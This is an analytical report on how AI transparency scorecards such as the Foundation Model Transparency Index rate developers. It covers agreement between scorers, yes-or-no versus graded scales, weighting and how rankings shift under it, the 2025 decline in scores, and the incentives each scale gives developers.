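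If the same is true elsewhere, a yes-or-no scorecard gains some reliability when any disclosure earns the point, but hardly any when the disclosure has to be adequate, as most FMTI indicators require. The evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory, covered 38 documents, and found only small differences.

Medical researchers have compared rating scales with different numbers of categories. In *Comparing the reliability of the single leg squat test*, two physical therapists rated how well people squatted on one leg. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 with two categories, 0.61 with three and 0.33 with four. In *Vocal cord movement*, kappa among consultants was 0.52 with five categories and 0.68 with three.

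Both studies used kappas that give no credit for near misses, so some of the drop comes from having more boundaries. *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* notes that kappa generally falls as the number of levels rises, and recommends weighted kappa for scales with more than two levels. Raters judging movement by eye also have less to guide them than raters comparing a document with a written rubric. These studies therefore don't show that raters can reliably use three levels but not four.

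Clear definitions of each level may matter more than the number of levels. In the security study, the assessors disagreed mostly where the evidence was a written description rather than a separate file they could inspect. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, uses a five-level rubric but defines only levels 1 and 5. The paper acknowledges that scores of 2, 3 and 4 therefore reflect its authors' judgement, and that nobody tested whether independent raters would agree. It also marks three developers' disclosures as full, partial or not reported. A "partial" can mean that a developer covered only one method or published a summary instead of the raw data.

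Publishing the reasons for each score partly substitutes for testing whether raters agree. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 criteria. They list subjective judgement as a limitation, but they published quotes and reasoning for all 780 scores. Readers can check any score they doubt, though they can't tell how often a second rater would have chosen a different one.

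### What searchers find and miss

Two raters can agree and both be wrong if neither has seen the relevant document. *ES-Trace* (2026) measured how the choice of documents affects results for 26 models that write computer code, across 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. Model cards alone contained no evidence for 55% of the combinations of model and aspect. This fell to 34% after the researchers followed references to other documents. The difference was clearest for emissions. The average score was 0.19 in model cards and 1.88 in technical papers, so anyone who read only the model cards would have concluded that these developers disclosed almost nothing about emissions.

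For six companies in the 2025 FMTI, Wan and colleagues also compared their AI agent's search with their own. The agent, built on Claude 4, could make up to 10 web searches per indicator and read PDFs, but it looked only at the company's own sites. Team members then judged which search had found more relevant information. The table gives the average number of indicators per company.

| Subject of the indicators | Agent found more | People found more |
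|---|---|---|
| Resources behind the model (34) | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| The model and its release (30) | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Use and effects (36) | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| All 100 | 13 | 8 |

People did better on resources, probably because that information is usually in a few long documents that a searcher has to read closely. The agent did better on use and effects, where the information is spread over many pages. For Mistral, it found more than the team on 17 indicators and less on six. Claude 4 is a 2025 model, so a current agent would probably miss less.

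One search found more than the other on an average of 21 of the 100 indicators. The extra material wouldn't always have changed a score, and the team combined both sets of results before scoring. But a scorecard that relied on only one search would have used weaker evidence for many indicators, and it is unknown what information both searches missed.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the disagreements between scorers in 2023 to one scorer overlooking relevant information or to the two interpreting an indicator differently. In 2024, both scorers read the same report from each developer, so neither had to search for information. Agreement still barely changed, which suggests that most disagreements were about interpretation. This isn't certain, because the developers were also different and the new reports may have contained more borderline disclosures.

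The rise to 89.4% in 2025 has several possible causes. The team rewrote most of the indicators and gave companies sample answers for the first time, and Wan and colleagues found that the answers became more standardised. Scores were also much lower than in 2024, so there were probably more clear 0s.

### What changes when companies reply

In 2023, eight of the ten companies contested some of their scores, an average of 8.75 each, and gained an average of 1.25 points. They could cite only information that was already public on 15 September 2023, so a company could gain a point only if the scorers had overlooked or misjudged something.

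In 2025, when companies could also add to their disclosures, the average gain was 9.71 points. The median was nine, so a few large gains don't explain the average. Wan and colleagues don't say how many of these points came from new information rather than corrected mistakes. The small gain in 2023 suggests that corrections contributed less than new information, although the indicators and most of the companies had changed by 2025.

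When companies reply to their scores, they have good reason to contest a 0 they think is unfair but little reason to point out a 1 they didn't earn. Scores will therefore also tend to rise at this stage, even if the scorers erred equally often in both directions.

### How much comes from the scale and how much from the evidence

The 138 disagreements in 2025 average 10.6 per company. Settling each one by coin toss would typically have moved a company's total by less than two points either way, because most of the errors would have cancelled out. The average gain from company replies was several times larger, so the evidence available to the scorers affected totals more than whether they agreed.

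The coin-toss figure doesn't account for any leniency the scorers shared. If both rounded borderline disclosures up, they would agree and the total would still be too high. Agreement rates also can't show whether a threshold is in the right place, since both scorers apply the same one.

The scale matters much more when both scorers have already found the same partial disclosure. If the developer has never published the rest, more searching won't help, so the score depends on the rubric.

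## From ratings to totals, rankings and trends

Each of the FMTI's 100 indicators is worth one point, and a developer's total is the sum of its points. A scorecard with "low", "medium" and "high" levels can't be totaled this way until someone decides how much each level is worth, and that decision can change which developer comes first.

### Turning levels into numbers

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that rank countries, gives restaurant star ratings as an example of an ordinal scale. The stars only put restaurants in order, so any other numbers in the same order would describe them equally well. Adding such numbers makes sense only if the gaps between them mean something.

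Suppose developer A gets a medium on each of three indicators, while developer B gets two highs and a none. The table shows five ways to add up their ratings.

| Value of none, low, medium, high | A (medium, medium, medium) | B (high, high, none) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 6 | 8 | B |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | 9 | 8 | A |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (yes-or-no, medium earns the point) | 3 | 2 | A |
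| 0, 0, 0, 1 (yes-or-no, only high earns the point) | 0 | 2 | B |

The result depends on whether three mediums are worth more than two highs. If "none" is worth 0, A leads when a medium is worth more than two-thirds of a high, and B leads when it is worth less. Even spacing makes a medium worth two-thirds of a high, so A and B tie. Even spacing is itself a judgment that moving from silence to a vague statement is worth as much as moving from a good disclosure to a complete one.

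Some rankings stay the same whatever values are assigned to the four levels, as long as the levels stay in order. If A had a high and two mediums, and B had two mediums and a low, A would always lead because its ratings, sorted from best to worst, would be at least as good as B's in every position. In the original example, B's two best ratings beat A's two best, but A's worst beats B's worst, so the leader depends on the values. A scorecard maker can use this check to find out which rankings don't depend on its choice of values.

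Another option is to report each developer's middle rating, which uses only the order of the levels. B's middle rating is high and A's is medium, so B ranks higher. The lowest rating also uses only the order, but it puts A ahead, because A's lowest is medium and B's is none. Neither summary can show whether it is better to be fairly open about everything or very open about most things.

### Equal points are still weights

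With yes-or-no scoring, no one has to assign values to middle levels, but someone still has to decide how much each indicator should count. For example, a scale worth 0, 1, 2 and 4 points gives the same result as three yes-or-no indicators, one for each step up the scale, worth 1, 1 and 2 points.

Splitting a topic into more indicators also gives it more weight. Suppose a scorecard has one indicator for environmental impact and one for usage. Developer C discloses everything about its environmental impact and nothing about usage, and developer D does the reverse, so they tie 1–1. If the scorecard's makers then split environmental impact into electricity, carbon and water, C leads 3–1, although neither developer has published anything new. Counting each new indicator as a third of a point would preserve the tie, but the FMTI counts every indicator as a full point.

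The FMTI's weights therefore depend on how finely the team divided each topic. In 2025, the index had 12 indicators for how developers acquire training data, nine for compute, five for usage data and three for accountability. Seven indicators covered data labour in 2023, but only three of the 2025 indicators cover data that people make for the developer, so a company's treatment of its data workers now affects its total less than it did in 2023.

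Most indexes weight their indicators equally, but the OECD handbook warns that this still gives more weight to topics with more indicators. It also warns that indicators that rise and fall together can count the same thing twice.

Five indicators in the 2025 FMTI were perfectly correlated. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose the compute for the final training run, the compute including research, the energy used, the water used and the cost of the model. Both gained five points that no other company got. The OECD handbook recommends considering what indicators mean as well as how closely they correlate. On that test, all five seem worth keeping, even though they may look like double counting, because a model's water use, for example, doesn't tell anyone what the model cost.

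There is no objectively correct set of weights. A researcher who studies energy use would give compute more weight, while a hospital choosing a supplier would care more about risks. In one method from the OECD handbook, experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. This works best with no more than 10 to 12 indicators, because more would be too demanding. Experts could probably do this for the FMTI's topics, but not for its 100 indicators.

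### Which rankings survive a change of weights

The OECD handbook recommends testing an index by dropping indicators, changing the weights and combining the scores in other ways. Its makers can then publish the range of ranks that each country might have received. Readers can do a simple version of this for the FMTI, because Wan and colleagues publish the share of indicators on which each pair of companies got the same score. From that share and the totals, readers can calculate how many points each company earned that the other didn't.

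The last column of the table shows how many times more the trailing company's unique points would have to count for the two companies to tie.

| Leader and trailing company | Totals | Points only the leader earned | Points only the other earned | Extra weight needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 46, 35 | 13 | 2 | 6.5 times |
| Writer, Anthropic | 72, 46 | 36 | 10 | 3.6 times |
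| Writer, AI21 Labs | 72, 66 | 23 | 17 | 1.35 times |
| Google, Amazon | 41, 39 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 times |
| DeepSeek, Meta | 32, 31 | 15 | 14 | 1.07 times |

Anthropic would stay ahead of OpenAI under almost any reasonable weights, because OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic didn't, for its bug bounty and its policy on keeping and deleting data. But someone who cares a little more about the eight indicators on which Amazon scored and Google didn't could fairly rank Amazon above Google. Even Writer's six-point lead over AI21 Labs is sensitive to the weights, because the two companies disclosed quite different things.

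A table of topic scores in the 2025 paper gives another check. It covers 15 topics, which contain 89 of the 100 indicators, and averages each company's percentages, weighting every topic equally. The order is nearly the same as in the totals, but Amazon moves ahead of Google (42% to 40%) and Meta ahead of DeepSeek (37% to 33%).

The two swaps have different causes. On the 89 indicators in the table, Google and Amazon tie at 35 points, and weighting the topics equally puts Amazon ahead. Meta already leads DeepSeek 31 to 27 on those indicators, because the table omits 11 indicators on which DeepSeek earned five points and Meta earned none. The choice of indicators can therefore matter as much as their weights.

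Readers shouldn't make much of a gap of one or two points in the FMTI. The broad groups are much more solid.

### Profiles instead of totals

A total also lets openness on one topic make up for secrecy on another. OpenAI and DeepSeek had similar totals, 35 and 32, but they got different scores on 47 of the 100 indicators. They would have differed on about 45 if each had earned its points on indicators picked at random.

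| Topic | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0% | 44% |
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 0% |
| How the developer releases and updates the model | 63% | 63% |

A profile like this is more useful than the totals to most people with a specific question. The OECD handbook has a similar example from an index of countries' technology. Finland and Japan had close totals, 74 and 70, but Finland scored 19 on patents and Japan scored 100.

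Profiles work especially well for scorecards that use levels, because nobody has to convert the levels into numbers. Developer A's profile is "medium, medium, medium" and B's is "high, high, none", and readers can decide which they prefer.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, also limits how much one topic can offset another. Low scores reduce it more than they reduce an ordinary average, and a single 0 makes the whole result 0. On the 15 topics in the 2025 table, 11 of the 13 companies would score 0 because each got nothing on at least one topic. Only IBM and Writer would score above 0. The method would therefore need some adjustment before it could be used to rank AI developers.

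The main argument for totals is that they attract attention. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between people who favor a single number because it interests the press and policymakers, and others who would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. Both sides have a point. A newspaper is more likely to print that IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14 than to print 15 percentages for each of 13 companies.

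The FMTI publishes both totals and topic scores. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that indexes can oversimplify, and they showed scores on 13 topics beside the totals. This seems the best arrangement, as long as people who cite the total also look at the topic scores. But each topic score is also a total, so it can hide which items a developer disclosed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each got 20% for the properties of their training data, and only the individual scores show that all three earned their single point for disclosing the data's size.

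### What the fall from 58 to 40 shows

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the FMTI team, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It also notes that the criteria had changed. Because of that change, the averages don't support a claim as strong as the headline.

Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies the team scored. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell by only five or six points, to 49. The five companies that appear only in the 2024 edition averaged about 63, while the four that the team first scored in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Replacing those five with these four would have lowered the overall average a lot even if no company had changed its behaviour.

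The smaller fall among the nine companies is also hard to interpret, because 55 of the 2025 indicators were new and only nine indicators were unchanged. A company could therefore publish the same things in both years and get a different score. Among the nine companies, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Mistral fell by 37 and Meta by 29.

The way the team collected evidence changed too. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025. This matters most for indicators about the resources behind a model. Wan and colleagues found that on 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Mistral lost all 15 of the resource points it had in 2024, and some of that loss may be because it didn't write its own report.

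But missing reports probably don't explain the whole gap between companies that wrote reports and those that didn't, because the second group seems to be somewhat less open in general. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators where the evidence would have to be public anyway, such as released code or terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

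Rankings have some advantages over scores for tracking change, because making a test equally harder for every company doesn't change their order. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025. This doesn't prove that they became more secretive, since new indicators can favour some companies over others. A company's rank can also fall because its competitors improved. AI21 Labs, for example, gained 41 points between 2023 and 2025.

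Bommasani and colleagues point out on the index's results page that the 2025 average was still four points above the 2023 average. This comparison has the same problem in the other direction, so the increase isn't good evidence of progress.

The OECD handbook calls a change in definitions or methods a break in the series. It suggests keeping weights fixed to study how something evolves, and changing them to set priorities or define best practice. The FMTI team updated its indicators for the second purpose, which was reasonable given how much AI had changed. It could have linked the new scores to the old ones by also scoring the nine returning companies against the old indicators. That would have required 900 extra scores, and scorers would have had to search for much of the evidence because the companies' 2025 reports didn't address the old questions.

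### Disclosures that companies withdrew

The best evidence of a decline comes from the companies' own disclosures. Wan and colleagues compared disclosures from the two years and found several cases in which a company had stopped publishing information it had published before.

| Company and subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs, energy used in training | 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours | A statement that its compute providers have sustainability programmes |
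| OpenAI, compute provider | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| OpenAI, enforcement of its usage rules | Human reviewers and automated systems, with warnings, suspensions and bans | A statement that the model can refuse to use its image tool |
| Meta, hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, without the number of chips |
| Meta, behaviour that the model should avoid | Three categories, such as criminal activities and unqualified advice | Nothing |

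These examples don't depend on the averages or the point values. OpenAI named its compute provider for one model but not for the next, which is a loss of information. "Withdrawn" here means that a company didn't publish the equivalent fact about its newer model, not that it deleted what it had published about the older one.

Meta's hardware disclosure earned no point in 2025 because it gave the hours of chip time, while the indicator requires the number of chips. But the hours are arguably more useful for estimating how much computing the training took, since the number of chips doesn't show how long they ran.

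Wan and colleagues also include Mistral, which had released the weights of Mistral 7B, the model scored in 2024, but not those of Medium 3, the model scored in 2025. This changes what outsiders can do with the company's flagship model, but it doesn't show that Mistral became more secretive about any one model. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* acknowledges that scoring a developer on a single model is a limitation.

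The examples support the claim that some important companies published less about their 2025 models than about their earlier ones, on subjects that outsiders care about. That claim is narrower than the headline. A handful of examples can't establish how common the decline was, and IBM and Writer published more.

### Changes too small to move a score

Some changes in disclosure don't affect scores. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's TPUv4 chips. In 2025, it disclosed about 1,500 processors of three types, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. The 2025 answer is vaguer, but the score stayed the same. A company that improved its answer from rough to exact would also have kept the same score.

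Rating by level also hides changes within a level. According to the OECD handbook, categorical scales discard a lot of information and make increases over time hard to track. Under PAI's 2025 levels, for example, a process could go from seven adopters to 12 and still be rated high.

Small changes are easier to detect in a total than in a single score. Suppose every disclosure on a 100-indicator scorecard improves by 5% of the distance from no disclosure to full disclosure. If the disclosures were spread evenly over that distance, about five would cross a yes-or-no threshold, and the total would rise by about five points. Four evenly spaced levels would have three thresholds, so about 15 disclosures would cross one, but each crossing would add only a third of a point and the total would rise by the same amount. The extra levels would make the increase steadier from year to year.

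In practice, disclosures are spread unevenly. Many companies publish nothing on a topic, and a company that improves its disclosure slightly may still be far from any threshold.

Progress labels, such as those in PAI's 2026 report, could avoid this problem because a rater who compares two years' disclosures directly can give credit for an improvement within a level. But the labels need their own thresholds. Also, if a developer became much more open by making "limited" progress every year for five years, no single label would show it.

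The three labels also have no option for going backwards, so if AI21 Labs' missing energy figure were rated this way, it would get "limited" progress at worst.

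## What each scale rewards developers for doing

A developer that has read a rubric can work out which disclosures will raise its score. Yes-or-no scoring gives it no credit for disclosure below the threshold and no extra credit for going beyond it. A graded scale also gives credit for partial disclosure, but a developer may then settle for a "low" or "medium" score that takes little effort to earn.

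### What each further disclosure earns

Suppose a developer is deciding how much to publish about the energy it used in training. The table shows how much each further disclosure would add to its score under four scoring rules that each award at most one point.

| Further disclosure | Yes-or-no, total required | Yes-or-no, total and method required | Four levels, evenly spaced | Four levels worth 0, 0.1, 0.75 and 1 |
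|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it tracks its energy use | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Gives the total | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Explains the method | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Breaks the total down by training stage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The argument for yes-or-no scoring is that it rewards developers only for publishing what outsiders need. A statement that a company tracks its energy use earns nothing, because outsiders can do little with it. The argument for scoring in levels is that it gives a developer that won't publish its total energy use a reason to publish something, and a developer that has published the total a reason to explain it.

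Which rule gets developers to disclose more depends on how much staff time disclosure takes, how much legal risk it creates and how much it helps competitors. Suppose that, measured in points, this burden is 0.04 for one developer if it publishes the statement alone, 0.6 if it publishes the total, and 0.9 if it publishes the total with its method. A second developer's burdens are half as large, and a third's are twice as large. If each chooses the option with the highest score after subtracting the burden, they publish the following.

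| Developer's costs | Yes-or-no, total required | Yes-or-no, total and method required | Four levels, evenly spaced | Four levels worth 0, 0.1, 0.75 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Total | Total and method | Total and method | Total and method |
| Middle | Total | Total and method | Statement only | Total |
| High | Nothing | Nothing | Statement only | Statement only |

These figures are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If the burden of full disclosure were worth 1.1 points instead of 0.9 to the middle developer, that developer would disclose nothing under the strict yes-or-no rule. But the example shows that much of the danger of an easily earned "low" comes from giving that level a third of the credit. When the statement earns only a tenth of a point, the middle developer also publishes the total.

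Splitting a topic into several yes-or-no indicators can have the same weakness as evenly spaced levels, because a developer can collect the easy points and stop. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that some developers disclosed information on risks, mitigations and data labour only for the least demanding indicators.

A single company has much less to gain from PAI's 2025 levels, because they rate the whole field. A new adopter changes the published level only if it is the first, fourth or seventh, and even then it gets no score of its own. A company might still like to appear in the report as a good example.

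### New disclosures in 2024, fewer reports in 2025

The 2024 FMTI is the best evidence that developers respond to a scorecard. The indicators and thresholds were the same as in 2023, so companies could see what would earn a point. According to Stanford CRFM (2024), all 14 companies disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each earned about half their points from new information. Writer, for example, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity.

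A point on a scorecard is a small reward for a disclosure that could get a company sued, and companies were much less forthcoming with such disclosures. The average score for compute rose from 17% to 51%, while the score for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. The 2024 team attributes the fall to legal risk, since a company that opens its data may reveal copyrighted, private or illegal material.

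Developers gave the team other reasons for leaving indicators blank. Some didn't have the information, and producing it would have been expensive. At large companies, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to agree before anything was disclosed. A graded scale might not make agreement much easier, because a rough figure could need the same approvals as an exact one.

The share of contacted developers that submitted reports fell from 74% (14 of 19) for the 2024 edition to 30% (seven of 23) for 2025. All seven had taken part before. One company that declined said that this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. Yet Wan and colleagues found that the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. The four companies with that focus averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for those that sell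 to both businesses and consumers.

Customers may therefore influence what developers disclose more than the scale does. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made the model. Some developers told the 2024 team they were taking part because customers had asked about transparency.

Security against model theft is a more encouraging case from 2025. Earlier research found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House certain security practices had published nothing about keeping that promise. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing how they protect their model's weights. Wan and colleagues say that the index led some of them to publish new information. Even Anthropic and Google, which cited security as a reason for withholding information on other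 indicators, earned this point. The two samples differ, but the result suggests that a modest threshold can get companies to disclose something on a sensitive subject.

None of this isolates the effect of yes-or-no scoring, because every edition of the FMTI has used it. The 2024 team also began asking companies for reports and spent weeks discussing scores with them, and either could have led to new disclosures under any scale. Participation then halved while the scale stayed the same, so something else must have changed. The stricter indicators may have put some companies off, but so may lawsuits, competition or a lack of staff.

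A proper test would give partial credit on a random half of the indicators, tell companies in advance, and compare what they publish on each half.

### Five large companies in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In 2025 they all ranked in the middle of the FMTI, with scores between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to be highly transparent.

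Their earlier scores fit this idea fairly well.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 42 | 19 | 15 |

In 2023, the five developers included the highest scorer, Meta, and the lowest, Amazon. Amazon gained 29 points the next year, as a company embarrassed by coming last might do. Meta let its score fall by almost half between 2024 and 2025, apparently without much worry about losing its place.

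But there are other explanations. A company that starts at the top or bottom has more room to move towards the middle than away from it, and the 2025 indicators were mostly new. The five also guard information about data and compute more closely than smaller companies do, and can afford staff to write usage and privacy policies, which earn points elsewhere in the index. These shared traits alone could put them near the middle. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, and Meta's pattern of points differs quite a lot from those of the other four.

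If large companies mainly want to avoid last place, evenly spaced levels would make that easier. Thirty vague statements worth a third of a point each would earn a company 10 points. Under yes-or-no scoring with adequate thresholds, it would need 10 real disclosures to earn as many.

### What restaurant grades suggest

Public grades have a longer history in food hygiene. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the health improvement.

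Inspectors score restaurants out of 100, but the cards show only a letter, and an A requires at least 90 points. Makofske (2020) argues in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* that this creates a stronger incentive to manipulate scores just below a cut-off than publishing the number would. A suspicious number of inspections end with a score of 90.

*Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) examines restaurant violations for which inspectors can deduct two or four points, depending on severity. It finds that inspectors under-reported severity when the letter grade was at stake. In 2017, the county added a three-point penalty for committing more than one four-point violation. Before then, a restaurant with one four-point violation and a second, borderline one would have scored 92 or 94 and kept its A either way. Under the new rule, it still scores 94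 if the inspector calls the second violation minor, but it scores 89 and loses its A if the inspector calls that violation severe.

The rule seems to have backfired. Inspectors' use of the smaller deduction rose by 46% where the rule newly put the letter grade at stake, relative to very similar inspections where it didn't. The inspectors who reacted most to the cut-off appeared to be stricter than their colleagues in general, and possibly more reliable.

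Even careful scorecard graders can be lenient when a small judgement has a large public consequence. The FMTI's scorers usually rounded up borderline disclosures in 2023, and companies can contest individual points.

However, a single generous decision matters much less in the FMTI than in a restaurant inspection. It changes the total by one point out of 100, and the team publishes the total as a number, so no company moves from one letter grade to another. The team also publishes the evidence and reasons for each score. Readers can check a disclosure years later, which isn't possible with the state of a kitchen on inspection day. A company that doesn't like the FMTI can decline to take part, although the team may score it anyway.

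The restaurant evidence also doesn't favour graded scales over yes-or-no scoring, because letter grades are a graded scale. The problem came from converting a 100-point score into a few grades. A scorecard that converted each company's total into "low", "medium" or "high" would probably create the same pressure at its cut-offs.

### Gaming, and transparency as a shield

The FMTI team warned in the index's first edition that developers could game it. A developer could add minor details on lenient indicators, or explain that it doesn't share certain information, since the 2023 rules gave credit for such explanations. The team advised people to use the index alongside other measures of companies' conduct. This is good advice for readers but doesn't change which disclosures earn points.

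By 2025, stated refusals had become common enough that how a scale scores them matters. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information on 33 indicators and Google on 30, and Anthropic's report calls the information proprietary on 27. If every refusal had earned a point, Amazon's total could have been as high as 72, the same as Writer's, instead of 39.

When a company follows the rubric closely, it is harder to tell whether it is gaming the scorecard or the scorecard is working as intended. Almost all of IBM's 2025 answers copied the format of the team's sample answers, and IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history. IBM did supply the information requested, such as energy use and the cost of the model, and the standard format makes its answers easier to compare. Copying would be a problem if a company could earn the point by using the right phrases without giving any facts, which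 is more likely on indicators that accept a general description.

The team also worried that companies would use transparency to avoid regulation. A company that might have to pay data workers more, or give up a risky use of its model, could offer to disclose its practices instead. In 2023 the team argued that requiring disclosure may still be better than stricter rules for many of its indicators, because the industry was young and stricter rules could hurt small and open developers most. The first reason is weaker now. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 billion consumer users after three years.

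Wan and colleagues have also used low scores to argue for regulation. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies are most secretive about, and they suggest that policymakers consider whether to step in. This makes the index hard for the industry as a whole to use as an argument against regulation, although a company with a high score still could. Levels might be more useful to a company's lobbyists, since "medium" sounds like progress even when it rests on vague statements.

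### Objections from critics and companies

The most detailed outside critique appeared within days of the first FMTI, on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. The critics had a stake in the matter, because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the open models in the index.

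Some critics of the index cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. They argue that the index was mostly a "pay-to-win game" in which a company could hire people to write something about every indicator, whether or not it helped anyone. This would favour large companies over independent researchers and new competitors.

The 2025 results only partly support the critics. Effort clearly helps, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't. But apart from IBM, the largest companies didn't finish at the top. Amazon, Google and Meta could easily afford the staff for this work, yet all three finished well behind Writer and AI21 Labs.

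EleutherAI's post also points out that some indicators work as levels, which it calls "virtual levels." In 2023, for example, a developer could earn one point for describing its model's limitations, another for demonstrating them, and a third for having outsiders evaluate them. The post objects that this gives some topics extra weight without any discussion of that choice. This is a fair objection to the weighting but a less convincing one to splitting, because the separate scores still show which step a developer has taken.

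The critics also counted more than 10 indicators that made no sense for a freely downloadable research model, such as how the developer handles appeals from banned users. They objected that a developer that had received no government inquiries would get 0 unless it said so. The FMTI team told them it would award points to a developer that stated it didn't store or sell user data, but the critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later ask about.

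That seems right for a small research project, but less so for a company that receives the questions and has weeks to answer them. The "not applicable" mark that several companies requested in 2024 would solve much of the problem, but adding levels wouldn't.

The critics' most serious charge was that the index undervalued openness. By their count, releasing a model's weights and training data was worth only three points out of 100. The FMTI team replied that releasing weights helped a developer earn six points, but the critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. Partial credit wouldn't solve this problem, which comes from the choice of indicators. Lambert describes transparency as "openness in good faith", an attractive idea that would be very hard to score under either rule.

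Companies' published objections are mostly about disclosing particular facts. Google told the 2025 team that exact compute figures, combined with a model's size, architecture and a summary of its data, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds models. If so, each additional disclosure carries more risk than the last, while the FMTI awards one point for each. A company in that position might disclose a rough range if it received credit for one, provided the range was too wide to help a rival.

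Some companies also say they tell their customers more than they tell the public. Neither the FMTI nor PAI gives credit for this private disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that assessing information given to governments or business customers could encourage more such disclosure. But PAI warns in its 2026 report that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which can't replace public information. Giving private and public disclosure the same credit would encourage that shift, and scorers would have trouble checking what a company had told its customers.

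No comparable critique of the graded scorecards seems to have appeared by early December 2026. PAI's levels may have attracted less criticism because they don't rank companies. Much of the EleutherAI critique would also apply to a graded ranking, especially the charge that a company can raise its score by writing more without revealing much. The EU rubric allowed this by giving points for generic statements.
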